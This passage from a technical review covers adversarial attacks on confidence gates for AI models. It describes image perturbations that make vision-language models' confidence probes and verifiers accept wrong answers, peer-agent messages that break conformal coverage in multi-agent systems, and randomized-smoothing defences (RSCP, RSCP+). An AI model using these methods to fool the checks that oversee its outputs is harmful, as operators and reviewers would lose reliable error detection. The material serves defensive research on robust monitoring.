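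The attacks had the largest effect on InternVL on POPE, where the gate had been deferring 90% of wrong answers. The transferred attack moved 84.8% of all wrong answers from deferred to accepted, about 94% of those the gate had been deferring. The direct attack moved 89.4%, nearly all of the deferred ones.

InternVL normally answers 89.5% of POPE questions correctly. The table applies the measured rates to 10,000 questions at that accuracy. The counts are approximate and assume that the gate still accepts the wrong answers it already accepted.

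| | Clean images | Transferred attack | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 8,950 | 2,600 | 1,880 | 780 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 1,050 | 105 | 995 | 1,044 |
| Accuracy among accepted answers | 96.1% | 65.4% | 42.8% |
| Accuracy if the system accepts everything | 89.5% | 89.5% | 89.5% |

On clean images the gate accepts 29% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, so the accepted group is better than the whole. Under the transferred attack it accepts 21% of the right answers and 95% of the wrong ones, so the accepted group is worse. In general, if a share $p$ of all answers is right, and the gate accepts a share $a$ of the right answers and $b$ of the wrong ones, then the accuracy among accepted answers is

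$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

which is lower than $p$ exactly when $a<b$. The model's error rate therefore affects how much harm the gate does, but not whether it is worse than no gate.

By this test, the gate did worse than accepting everything in 8 of the 12 pairings under the transferred attack and in all 12 under the direct attack. The four exceptions under the transferred attack were Gemma's three pairings and Molmo on POPE. At natural error rates, accuracy among accepted answers was 32% to 83% under the direct attack and 87% to 97% on clean images.

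For InternVL on POPE, an attacker could do this by altering only 2% of the submitted images. The gate becomes worse than having no gate once it accepts more than 29% of the wrong answers, or about 305 of the 1,050. It already accepts 105, so the attacker needs to push confidence above the threshold for another 200 and can leave the correctly answered images unchanged.

"Worse" here refers to the quality of the answers that get through. A gate can never accept more wrong answers than would pass without it, and under the transferred attack it accepts 995 compared with 1,050. The problem is that reviewers do almost as much work but can catch far fewer errors. On clean images, they check about 7,300 deferred answers and can catch 945 errors, while under attack they check about 7,100 and can catch 55.

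A stricter confidence threshold would not have helped. In a pool where half the answers were wrong, the attack raised the area under the risk-coverage curve for this pairing from 0.326 to 0.846. The worst possible area for such a pool is about 0.847, which occurs when every wrong answer is ranked above every right one. Accepting only the most confident tenth of the answers would therefore have let through almost nothing but errors.

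A certificate on the threshold would not help either, because the altered images break exchangeability. Even on ordinary data, certifying a threshold for these models can mean rejecting many of their answers. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) used about 1,000 labelled questions on medical images to certify that at most 20% of accepted answers were wrong. With confidence measures that had no medical training, the best threshold shared by five models accepted 11.5% of the answers. A separate threshold for each of the three most accurate models accepted about half of that model's answers. At a 10% error limit, no shared threshold could be certified.

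### Training a probe to resist

An obvious remedy is to train a probe whose score does not move under attack. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained new probes on the same internal activity, with a penalty on the largest change in score that an answer-preserving attack could cause. A higher penalty weight puts more emphasis on keeping the score stable during training. The table gives the AUROC on clean and then on attacked images for three of the 12 pairings.

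| Penalty weight | Gemma, POPE | LLaVA, POPE | LLaVA, VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.865 / 0.061 | 0.818 / 0.290 | 0.754 / 0.209 |
| 1 | 0.862 / 0.059 | 0.828 / 0.194 | 0.731 / 0.321 |
| 3 | 0.829 / 0.103 | 0.827 / 0.190 | 0.710 / 0.426 |
| 10 | 0.629 / 0.385 | 0.768 / 0.544 | 0.674 / 0.521 |

As the probes become harder to attack, they also become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. A probe cannot change the internal activity it reads, so it can resist an attack only by ignoring the parts that the attack changes, and those parts also carry much of the information about whether the answer is right. In the extreme case, changes to the image cannot affect a score that uses only the text, but the text-only score the researchers tried was too weak to run a gate.

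Before training, the researchers defined success as an AUROC above 0.55 under attack, which is only slightly better than chance, and a clean AUROC higher than the answer's wording alone could give. No probe met both conditions in any pairing of model and dataset. LLaVA on POPE came closest, with 0.755 on clean images and 0.536 under attack, averaged over three runs.

The evidence for a trade-off is strong, but it doesn't prove that every probe must fail. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the researchers saved computation by training against a weaker attack than the one they used in testing, and training against a stronger one might have produced more robust probes. The twelfth pairing, LLaVA on VQAv2, used the full attack in training and reached 0.517 averaged over three runs. The researchers also built a probe by hand from the directions that the attack moved least, and it too lost the information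 that made the original useful.

### A second model as the check

Another option is to have a different model score confidence. In these tests, this verifier received the image, the question and the first model's answer, and judged whether the answer was right. The researchers formed 12 pairs from the same four models and gave the attacker increasing access to the verifier.

| Attacker's access to the verifier | Mean AUROC, all 12 pairs | Mean AUROC, nine pairs |
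|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 | 0.688 |
| None (images altered to attack the first model) | 0.571 | 0.589 |
| Its yes-or-no decisions | 0.601 | 0.620 |
| Its numerical scores | 0.480 | 0.496 |
| Its internals (white-box) | 0.287 | 0.223 |

The nine pairs exclude the three with Molmo as the verifier. In one of those three, the white-box attack hardly lowered the AUROC because the attack software only approximated Molmo's image processing, which misdirected the search. In the other two, the verifier was no better than chance even on clean images. The nine-pair column is therefore the better guide to what a white-box attacker can do.

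An attacker with no access to the verifier does limited damage. The verifier's AUROC was 0.571, compared with about 0.05 for the first model's own confidence on the same altered images. The 0.571 is probably too low, because it counts the most harmful of several verifier scores for each image, including the score for the unaltered image. An attacker with no access could not tell which score was most harmful. This scoring method may also explain why an attacker who sees the verifier's decisions appears to do slightly less damage than one with no access.

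Seeing a verifier's numerical scores helps an attacker much more than seeing only its decisions. With access to scores, 600 queries per image were enough to reduce the verifier to chance. Operators should therefore keep a verifier's scores and weights private. Limiting queries would also help, as it does against the classifier attacks of Obadinma and colleagues. An attacker who saw only decisions needed a median of 132 queries to first change the strongest verifier's verdict, compared with 52 to 63 for weaker verifiers. The verdicts that never changed were mostly those the verifier had initially been surest of.

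Secret verifiers are harder for an attacker to reach, but they are a weaker check in ordinary use. Their mean AUROC on clean inputs is 0.655, lower than that of most of the internal measures.

### Limits of the attack

The attacker needs the answering model's internals, which are public for open-weight models but not for closed ones. Making the altered images on a substitute model, which worked against image classifiers, mostly failed here. The images lowered the AUROC of the word probabilities by 0.44 to 0.76 on the model they were made for, and by at most 0.051 on any other. That test used only images made on Gemma and LLaVA, and they were not designed to transfer. The attacker must also alter each image separately, because a single fixed pattern added to every image had about as little effect as random noise.

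Compressing the image before it reaches the model reduces the effect. After the image was saved as a JPEG at quality 50, the attacker could still move P(IK) over 38% to 76% of the original range, and the compression corrupted 3% to 36% of the model's answers. The attacker did not know about the compression, and an adaptive attacker might get around it.

The same study also tested randomized smoothing. For LLaVA on GQA, averaging SAPLMA over heavy random noise gave an AUROC of 0.784 against the original attack, but only 0.200 against an attacker who took the noise into account. Robust conformal sets also use smoothing, but they are built to tolerate changes in the score up to a proven bound. The test did not include such a bound.

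Long answers gave mixed results. The researchers prompted three of the models to reason at length, and the fourth, Molmo, writes longer answers by default. The table shows the AUROC for two of the probes, first on clean inputs and then on attacked ones.

| Model | P(IK) | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.667 / 0.380 | 0.603 / 0.396 |
| Molmo | 0.676 / 0.430 | 0.615 / 0.432 |
| InternVL | 0.672 / 0.621 | 0.666 / 0.621 |
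| LLaVA | 0.702 / 0.624 | 0.618 / 0.580 |

The attack had to keep some 90 words or word fragments identical, and only about 3% of its steps did. This difficulty alone cannot explain why InternVL and LLaVA resisted the attack, since the rate was the same for all four models. Model size, answer length and the strength of the signal on clean images did not explain it either. Word probabilities failed as a confidence signal on all four models, though for three of them they had been barely better than chance even on clean images.

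All the defences in the study left the answering model unchanged. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, trained such models end to end on attacked images. This improved question-answering accuracy under attack by a further 4.3% when the image encoder already resisted attack, but with an ordinary encoder it made the model worse on both clean and attacked images. They measured the quality of the answers, so it remains unknown whether such a model's confidence would remain reliable under an attack that leaves its answers unchanged. End-to-end training could in principle avoid the probes' trade-off, because it can change the model's internal activity, which a probe can only read.

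Each of the seven measures also comes from a single pass through the model. Other estimators query the model repeatedly and check whether the answers agree. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that rephrases the question and another that alters the image slightly and groups the sampled responses by meaning. The Gemma result gives some reason to think these estimators would be harder to fool, since Gemma's sampled answers stayed normal while the probe's ranking reversed. But that attack had to keep the word probabilities nearly fixed, and an attacker targeting a repeated-sampling measure would have no reason to do so.

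## Language models whose guarantee fails when other agents agree on a wrong answer

The attacks on images changed the input, but an attacker can also change only the context in which a model scores it. Language models that work in groups are vulnerable to this because each model often reads the others' answers before giving its own. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, set a conformal threshold for models answering alone, then applied it to the same models after they had read peers who all asserted the same wrong answer. The prediction sets should have contained the right answer 90% of the time, but did so only 74%.

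### The experiment

The main tests used four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The multiple-choice questions came from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. An answer's nonconformity score was one minus the probability the model gave that answer.

Each model first answered a question alone, then saw it again with short messages from six invented peers, who named an answer but gave no reasons. In some versions one peer had an official-sounding role, which made almost no difference. The table shows conformal coverage for the versions without that role, averaged over three runs with different messages.

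| Peers' answers | Coverage, 90% target | Coverage, 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| No peers | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| All the same wrong answer | 73.9% | 86.4% |
| Mixed | 94.2% | 98.9% |
| All the right answer | 94.1% | 99.8% |

Coverage fell only when the other agents agreed on a wrong answer. With a 99% target, even that did no damage, but the sets then contained nearly every option. In a larger test with six models and seven kinds of task, coverage at the 90% target fell to 69.8%.

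### Where the lost coverage goes

Let $s_0$ be the right answer's nonconformity score when the model answers alone, $s_1$ its score after the model reads the peers, and $\hat\tau$ the threshold. The set contains the right answer when the score is at or below $\hat\tau$. Hu and Su write the loss of coverage as

$$\Pr[s_0\le\hat\tau]-\Pr[s_1\le\hat\tau]=\Pr[s_0\le\hat\tau<s_1]-\Pr[s_1\le\hat\tau<s_0]$$

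The first term on the right is the share of questions whose right answer the peers push out of the set, and the second is the share whose right answer they pull in. Questions whose right answer stays on the same side of the threshold cancel out. In the first of the three runs, the peers pushed the right answer out on 19.8% of questions and pulled it in on 3.2%, a net loss of 16.6 percentage points.

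This identity follows from arithmetic and holds for any change in the scores. It is useful because the net figure doesn't show gains and losses separately. Even when all the peers were right, the sets for 3.9% of questions lost the right answer, while those for 7.3% gained it.

Peers that give a wrong answer can still cause the right answer to be included, mostly when the model alone was confident in a different wrong answer. The peers draw probability away from that answer, and a little of it can end up on the right one.

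A model can also change its answer without losing coverage. In this test, the four models shared a threshold that kept any answer with a probability of at least 0.04%. Llama switched from the right answer to its peers' wrong one on about half the questions, but the right answer rarely fell below the threshold, so Llama's coverage was 99.3%.

### A larger loss behind the average

For the remaining tests, Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities and calibrated the result as a single system. Its overall coverage fell from 90.1% to 75.7%. The table groups the questions by the probability the system assigned to the right answer before it received any peers' answers. The last column gives each group's contribution to the overall change, in percentage points.

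| Confidence in the right answer | Coverage, no peers | Coverage, wrong peers | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 13.4% | 23.6% | +1.0 |
| 10–20% | 87.3% | 47.4% | −4.0 |
| 20–40% | 100% | 70.7% | −5.9 |
| 40–70% | 100% | 84.3% | −4.7 |
| Top 30% | 100% | 97.3% | −0.8 |

The second group lies just above the threshold, and its coverage nearly halves under attack. Conformal prediction does not guarantee coverage within such a group, but the group's coverage was close to the target without an attack, so the attack caused the drop.

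Two things weaken this result. Any rise in scores first pushes out the answers closest to the threshold, so a large fall there is partly due to the choice of group. The sample is also small, because half of the 300 questions the system answered went to calibration, leaving about 15 in the group. The group's coverage under attack varied by about 21 points from one random split to the next.

Better evidence comes from attackers who pick their targets without knowing the right answers. One queried the system beforehand and chose the 10% of questions on which it was least confident. Coverage on those questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%. Another saw only the prediction sets and chose the questions with the largest sets, which lowered coverage by 37.9 points. A third never queried the system and used a different model to guess which questions were hard, which lowered coverage by 36.4 points. Attacking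 a random 10% lowered coverage by 14.3 points.

Because the first attacker attacked only a tenth of the questions, a 40-point loss on them lowered the overall average by 4 points, from 90.1% to 86.0%. To measure a change that small, an operator would need to know the right answers to many live questions. When every question is attacked, the average falls to 76%, which Hu and Su call reassuring, but a 14-point shortfall would be much easier to detect.

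The attackers could choose questions without knowing the right answers, but the peers in the experiment always named a wrong option. An attacker who picked one of four options at random would name the right one a quarter of the time. Peers who agree on the right answer tend to raise coverage, so the damage would be at least a quarter smaller. An attacker who wants a particular bad outcome, such as approval of a fraudulent loan, would not have to guess.

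### Acting on the attacker's answer

*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for deciding when to act on the answer from a group of models that debate a question. The system averages the models' stated probabilities, uses them to form a conformal set of answers, and acts only if the set contains a single answer.

Debate can mislead a group even without an attacker. Of 1,963 exam questions on which three models first disagreed, 23.9% ended with all three agreeing on a wrong answer. Including questions on which they agreed from the start, the models agreed on a wrong answer in 586 cases. With a 95% target, the sets held more than one answer in 81.9% of those cases, so the gate would have deferred. A simpler rule that acted only when the top probability reached 0.95 would have deferred in 79.4%.

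Hu and Su rebuilt this gate with their four models and a 90% target, and calibrated it on answers the models gave alone. In 12.1% of the questions where peers flipped the system's top answer from right to wrong, the set held only the attacker's answer, and the gate acted on it.

That rate corresponds to about 8 of the 150 test questions. The gate acted on 44.6% of questions without peers, but on only 9.2%, or about 14, when peers gave wrong answers. The attack therefore mainly made the gate defer more often, though more than half of the answers it still acted on were the attacker's. An operator who counted actions would notice a fall from 45% to 9%, but probably not the smaller change caused by an attack on a tenth of the questions.

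Unlike Hu and Su's test, the original design by Wang and colleagues sets a separate threshold after each round of debate, using models that have already read one another's messages, so its calibration scores already reflect ordinary peer influence. Hu and Su's figures do not show how that version would perform under attack. But its guarantee requires an "unchanged debate pipeline", and an attacker who inserts messages after calibration breaks that condition too.

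### Which models give way

The next table shows each system's results when its peers agreed on a wrong answer. Each system was calibrated on its own answers with a 90% target. The band is the group just above the threshold, where every system had about 87% coverage without peers. The last column is the share of flipped questions on which the gate acted on the wrong answer.

| System | Coverage, all questions | Coverage, band | Acted on wrong answer |
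|---|---|---|---|
| Four models averaged | 75.7% | 47.4% | 12.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.1% | 70.6% | 0.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 81.2% | 76.3% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.0% | 69.0% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1% | 36.3% | 28.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.0% | 30.3% | 71.4% |

Gemma and the smaller Qwen model were about equally confident when answering alone, with an average probability of roughly 0.75 on the right answer. Wrong peers lowered this by 0.15 for Gemma and 0.75 for Qwen. Gemma's overall coverage stayed on target even though coverage in its band fell by 16 points, so on-target overall coverage does not rule out a drop within a band.

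Qwen2.5-32B was the most confident model when alone, and its gate was by far the most likely to act on a wrong answer after a flip. Hu and Su conclude that neither scale nor confidence protects a model. One large model is little evidence for that, and all six systems use 2024 models, which are much weaker than current ones.

Averaging several models gave little protection. In the band, the averaged system lost more coverage than three of its four members because all four read the same messages and moved in the same direction. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) combines several models' ratings and gives more weight to models that have agreed with the group before. Its coverage proof assumes independent cases from one population, so the proof does not apply if an attacker sways the whole group after calibration.

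An operator can measure this weakness before deployment by showing a model wrong answers from other agents and counting how often it changes a right answer. Across six models, those that changed right answers more often tended to lose more coverage. The rank correlation between these changes and coverage was −0.89 on the two main benchmarks and −0.71 on the larger set of tasks. Accuracy without other agents barely predicted coverage loss. The test can help an operator choose between candidates, but six models are too few to establish what rate of changed answers is safe.

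### Do the peers' messages count as input?

Whether weighting the calibration cases could correct for the attack depends on what counts as input. If the input is the question, the attack doesn't change it, so every weight is 1 and the weighting has no effect. Hu and Su define the input this way because the operator's guarantee is about questions.

One could reasonably count the other agents' messages as part of the input, since the model reads them along with the question. The attack then changes the inputs, but weighting the calibration cases still fails, as it does against any attacker who chooses the cases, because the attacker can change the messages at will. When models answer alone in calibration, there are also no calibration cases with messages to weight.

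The threshold fails under either definition. But counting the other agents' messages as input makes the gap in calibration obvious, and suggests calibrating on models that have already read such messages.

### Three changes to the threshold

Giving each model its own threshold corrects a distortion but doesn't recover most of the coverage lost under attack. Three of the four models gave the right answer almost no probability on 12% to 21% of questions, which made the shared threshold so loose that Llama looked immune. Switching from the shared threshold to separate ones lowered coverage under attack from 99% to about 72% for Llama and raised it from 34% to 61% for Qwen2.5-7B. Only Gemma stayed near the 90% target. With separate thresholds and a 95% target, coverage under attack returned to about 90% for Qwen2.5-7B and 88% for Mistral.

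Setting a stricter target or calibrating on attacked data makes the sets larger, so fewer of them contain only one answer. The table compares both methods with the original threshold for the averaged system, with wrong peers on every question.

| Calibration | Average set size, of 4 | Questions acted on | Flipped questions acted on wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, 90% target | 2.4 | 9.2% | 12.1% |
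| Alone, 95% target | 3.3 | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| With wrong peers, 90% target | 3.1 | 3.6% | 2.6% |

The 95% target still left coverage 21 points short in the band just above the new threshold. Calibrating on attacked data restored overall coverage to 90.0% and raised coverage in the original band from 47.4% to 83.9%. This works because it makes the calibration questions exchangeable with the attacked test questions again.

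The drawback is that the system now acts on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% before any attack. Most of that fall comes from the attack, which had already cut the figure to 9.2%. By the same arithmetic as before, roughly three in ten of the remaining actions would still use the attacker's answer, because a guarantee about the sets does not bound the error rate among accepted answers.

Hu and Su argue that operators usually cannot use this repair, since they would need to know which questions are under attack, and could then discard them. That is true if the operator wants to keep the normal threshold for all other questions. An operator could instead apply the cautious threshold to every question without knowing which are under attack, but this would defer more ordinary questions, and the operator would still have to guess what the attack will look like.

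### Calibrating against a list of attacks

Luo, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging*, assume the attacker has five options: four standard ways of altering an image, and no alteration at all. They compute a conformal threshold for each option and use the largest. If the attacker applies any one of the five to every image, the threshold is at least as high as that option requires, so coverage is at least the target.

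They then treat the choice of model as a game. The defender picks from models trained on different attacks, the attacker picks an attack from the list, and the attacker's payoff is the average size of the prediction set. In most of their tests, the best defence was to use a single model rather than choose among several at random.

The increase in set size depends heavily on the model. For abdominal scans in eleven classes, a normally trained model's sets averaged 1.27 classes on unaltered images when it was calibrated on such images. The largest threshold raised the average to 5.01. For models trained on attacked images, the average stayed between 1.24 and 1.34. On images of kidney cells in eight classes, even those models had about six classes per set under most attacks.

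In this work, "unknown" means that the operator does not know which of the five conditions applies. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker may use a type of attack outside this list, but they tested none. The threshold would still hold against an unlisted attack that raised the scores no more than the worst listed one, but there is no guarantee against an attack that raised them further. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes one candidate, an attack that is designed to enlarge prediction sets and does not need to know the defender's target.

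An attacker can break the guarantee even with only the attacks on the list, because the proof assumes that the same attack applies to every image. Suppose the sets miss the right answer on a different 10% of images under each of the five conditions. An attacker who chose the most harmful condition for each image could then cause misses on 50%. The operator can prevent this by taking the worst score over the whole list for each calibration image before setting the threshold, but this makes the sets larger.

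A known type of attack can also break the guarantee if its strength differs from the one used in calibration. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, calibrated on images attacked at one strength and tested at others. Coverage fell as the test attack grew stronger, and stayed within two percentage points of the 90% target only over a limited range of strengths. Calibrating on a stronger attack shifts this range towards stronger attacks. Their approximate theory, which covers small changes, predicts a narrower range when the model's confidence is more sensitive to the image and when more scores lie close to the threshold. They conclude that an operator who does not know the attack's strength cannot achieve the target coverage exactly.

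A list of peer messages would be harder to write than a list of image attacks, because image attacks have a measurable size, while messages can differ in number, tone and argument. The peers in Hu and Su's experiment gave no reasons, and peers who argued well for a wrong answer might be more persuasive. Coverage did not fall when the peers gave mixed answers, so an attacker who controls one agent among several honest ones may achieve much less than one who controls every message.

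### Beyond multiple choice

With only four options, a method can look robust by listing all of them. Hu and Su also tried adaptive prediction sets, which add up the probabilities of the likelier answers to decide which to include. The gate never acted on a flipped answer, but the sets contained an average of 4.0 of the four options, and the gate acted on only 4.5% of questions even without an attack.

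Coverage also falls when questions are harder and have more answer options. On MMLU-Pro, which normally offers ten options, coverage in the larger test fell from 87.7% to 62.3%, the biggest fall of any benchmark.

Most agent tasks don't come with a list of possible answers. For these tasks, Wang and colleagues suggest that a system could first generate candidate answers and then filter them with a conformal threshold. If the models read their peers' output while generating candidates, an attacker might keep the right answer from being generated, and then no threshold could recover it.

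## Smoothed scores: the first robust conformal guarantee, its flaw and its repair

Calibrating against a list of attacks gives no guarantee against attacks not on the list. In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) instead limited the size of the attacker's change and sought a guarantee against every change within that limit.

They first tested ordinary conformal prediction under white-box attacks on the test images. With a 90% target, coverage fell to 27.3% on CIFAR-10, 29.2% on CIFAR-100 and 38.0% on ImageNet. The nonconformity score was one minus the softmax output, and the attacks were standard ones that try to change the predicted label.

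The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ here limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. It was 0.125 for the two CIFAR sets and 0.25 for ImageNet, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so an attacker who spreads a change of 0.125 evenly moves each value by about half a brightness level.

### Raising the threshold

Suppose we know that no permitted change to an image can raise an answer's nonconformity score by more than $M$. If the true answer's score is at most the threshold $\tau$ on the original image, then it is at most $\tau+M$ on the attacked image. By the ordinary conformal argument, the true answer's original score is at most $\tau$ with probability at least 90%, so a system that uses the threshold $\tau+M$ covers the true answer at least 90% of the time under attack. This guarantee holds however the attacker chooses the permitted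 change and however accurate the model is.

$M$ is hard to find because a neural network's output can change sharply over a tiny distance, and nobody can check every permitted change. Gendler and colleagues avoided this problem with randomized smoothing, which scores many noisy copies of the image and averages the results. The distributions of noisy copies around two nearby images largely overlap, so the images' average scores cannot differ much.

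Let $s(x,y)$ be the original score, which must lie between 0 and 1, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise added to each pixel value. The smoothed score is

$$\tilde s(x,y)=\Phi^{-1}\big(\bar s(x,y)\big),\qquad \bar s(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[s(x+v,y)\big]$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses it. A change of length $\varepsilon$ can move $\tilde s$ by at most $\varepsilon/\sigma$, so $M=\varepsilon/\sigma$. Gendler and colleagues call the method randomly smoothed conformal prediction, or RSCP.

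### Why the limit is ε/σ

The limit comes from the worst possible scoring function. Suppose the average score at the original image is $p$, and an attacker moves the image by $\varepsilon$ in some direction. Of all the functions with average $p$ at the original image, the one whose average rises most after the move equals 1 at the points that the move makes relatively more likely and 0 everywhere else. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes the least robust classifier in the same way and traces the argument to the Neyman-Pearson lemma of 1933.

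For Gaussian noise, those points are all the ones beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the move. If the boundary lies at a distance $a$ from the original image, the average there is the chance that the noise carries a copy past it, $p=\Phi(-a/\sigma)$. After the move the boundary is only $a-\varepsilon$ away, and the average becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon-a}{\sigma}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

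On the $\Phi^{-1}$ scale, the worst function therefore rises by exactly $\varepsilon/\sigma$, and no other function rises by more. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) prove the result in this form in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, and Gendler and colleagues take it from that paper.

The $\Phi^{-1}$ scale is useful because the limit on it is always the same, whereas on the original scale the limit depends on the starting average. With $\varepsilon/\sigma=0.5$, an attack can raise an average of 0.50 to 0.69, but an average of 0.99 only to 0.998.

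If $\sigma=0.25$, $\varepsilon=0.125$, and the calibrated threshold on the average score is 0.80, the adjustment adds $\varepsilon/\sigma=0.5$ to $\Phi^{-1}(0.80)=0.842$. This raises the threshold to $\Phi(1.342)$, or about 0.91. Before the adjustment, an answer needed an average probability of at least 20% to enter the set, so a set could hold at most five answers. After it, an answer needs only about 9%, so a set can hold up to eleven.

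### What RSCP achieved

In tests by Gendler and colleagues, RSCP's coverage under attack was slightly above the 90% target. Most of the recovered coverage came from smoothing the scores and training the classifier on noisy images. With smoothed scores and an unadjusted threshold, coverage under an attack designed for smoothed models was already 86.8% on CIFAR-10, 87.1% on CIFAR-100 and 88.1% on ImageNet.

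An operator who keeps the threshold unchanged can use the same limit to find a lower bound on coverage under attack. In the example, lowering 0.80 by 0.5 on the $\Phi^{-1}$ scale gives 0.63. If 75% of the calibration scores are at or below 0.63, coverage under attack is at least about 75%.

A robust set also limits how often an attacker can make a gate accept a wrong answer, provided the gate accepts only when the set contains a single answer. A wrong acceptance means the set missed the true answer, which with a 90% target happens on at most 10% of submitted cases, attacked or not. The error rate among accepted answers can still be higher than 10%, as with ordinary conformal sets.

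A classifier trained only on clean images does badly on noisy copies, and RSCP with such a classifier produced sets averaging nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Training on noise fixes this but makes the classifier less accurate on clean images. The ResNet for CIFAR-10 was right on 89.9% of clean images after ordinary training, 75.2% after training with noise of $\sigma=0.25$, and 63.8% with $\sigma=0.5$. More noise reduces the rise in the threshold but weakens the classifier, and Gendler and colleagues found that $\sigma=2\varepsilon$ was a good compromise.

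That trade-off keeps the budgets small. The main ACE attack could move every pixel value by 0.005. On a 224-by-224 colour image, this allows a total change of about 1.9, nearly eight times the ImageNet budget. Covering that change with the same rise in threshold would require noise with a standard deviation of almost 4 on pixel values that run from 0 to 1. The ImageNet classifier's accuracy was already down to 47.7% at $\sigma=1$.

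RSCP raises the threshold whether or not anyone attacks, so its prediction sets are larger than necessary on unaltered images. Gendler and colleagues suggest running a detector for altered images and raising the threshold only when it finds one. The coverage guarantee would then depend on the detector, and Obadinma and colleagues found that detectors can miss attacks on confidence.

### The flaw

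The limit of $\varepsilon/\sigma$ applies to the exact average over all possible noise. Nobody can compute that average for a neural network, so the published algorithm estimates it from 256 noisy copies of each CIFAR image and 64 of each ImageNet image. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) pointed out that the guarantee ignores the error in this estimate, which can put an attacked image's estimate above the limit even when its exact average is within it.

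*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) had already accounted for sampling error. Its procedure classified an image using noisy copies and abstained unless one class won by a margin too large to be chance. RSCP adopted the sampling but didn't correct for its error. Gendler and colleagues noticed this gap and called a bound on the estimation error "an interesting future direction". They also found that using more than 256 noisy copies barely changed the coverage or the size of the prediction sets.

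A contrived case shows that the error can matter. Suppose the true answer scores 0 on one side of a flat boundary and 1 on the other, and every image lies at the same distance from the boundary, so that the exact average is always 0.80. With 256 copies, the estimates scatter around 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.025. A 90% coverage target puts the threshold at about 0.832, which RSCP raises to 0.928. An attacker who moves each image 0.125 deeper into the side that scores 1 lifts the exact average to 0.910. The estimates then fall at or below 0.928 only about 84% of the time, so coverage misses the 90% target.

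More copies would barely help in this case, because the threshold moves closer to 0.80 as the estimates become more precise. Coverage would be about 85% even with a very large sample.

Real images differ from one another much more than this, so sampling error matters less. When Yan and colleagues attacked the original RSCP, coverage was between 93% and 96% on all three datasets. The prediction sets met their coverage target in these tests, but there was no valid proof that they would meet it against another attack.

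### RSCP+

Bounding the sampling error of every score would repair the guarantee only if all the bounds held at once, because the threshold depends on the whole calibration set. Yan and colleagues give the example of 10,000 calibration cases, each with a bound that holds with probability 0.999. If the errors are independent, all the bounds hold together with a probability of about 0.00005. Making each bound more likely to hold would solve this but require a larger allowance for error. With 256 copies per image, keeping the total chance of failure at 0.001 would raise the allowance from about 0.12 to 0.18.

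The repair, RSCP+, avoids most of these bounds by using the estimate itself as the nonconformity score. Conformal prediction allows a random score if the system draws the noise the same way for every case. The estimates for the calibration images and an unattacked test image are then exchangeable, so the ordinary guarantee applies to them even though they contain errors. Only the step from the original test image to its attacked version still requires the exact averages.

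Write $\hat s$ for the estimate from $n$ noisy copies, $x$ for the original test image and $x'$ for the attacked one. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of $n$ independent numbers between 0 and 1 can stray from its expected value. In either direction, the error exceeds

$$h=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at most $\beta$. The proof uses this once on each side of the smoothing limit:

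1. The exact average on the original image is at most $\hat s(x,y)+h$, except with probability $\beta$.
2. The attack raises the exact average by no more than $\varepsilon/\sigma$ on the $\Phi^{-1}$ scale.
3. The estimate on the attacked image exceeds its own exact average by at most $h$, except with probability $\beta$.

Together, these steps give

$$\hat s(x',y)\ \le\ \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(\hat s(x,y)+h\big)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)+h$$

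with probability at least $1-2\beta$. The operator calibrates $\tau$ at $1-\alpha+2\beta$ instead of $1-\alpha$, to pay for the two possible failures, and includes every answer whose estimate is at or below the right-hand side with $\tau$ in place of $\hat s(x,y)$. For a 90% target and $\beta=0.001$, this means calibrating at 90.2%.

The operator never sees the original image and doesn't need to, because that image's estimate appears only in the proof, as the score the image would have received. The noise for the attacked image must be fresh. An attacker who could predict it could tailor the image to those particular noisy copies, and step 3 would fail.

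In the earlier example, with 256 copies and $\beta=0.001$, the correction $h$ is about 0.116. With the threshold kept at 0.80 for simplicity, adding $h$ gives 0.916, the attack can raise that to 0.970, and adding $h$ again gives 1.086. No score can exceed 1, so the set includes every answer. It is certain to contain the true one, which satisfies the guarantee, but it gives no information about the image.

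Yan and colleagues saw this in their experiments, where RSCP+ on its own returned all 10 classes on CIFAR-10, all 100 on CIFAR-100 and all 1,000 on ImageNet. In the example, 1,024 copies would still leave the bound slightly above 1, and 4,096 would lower it to 0.956.

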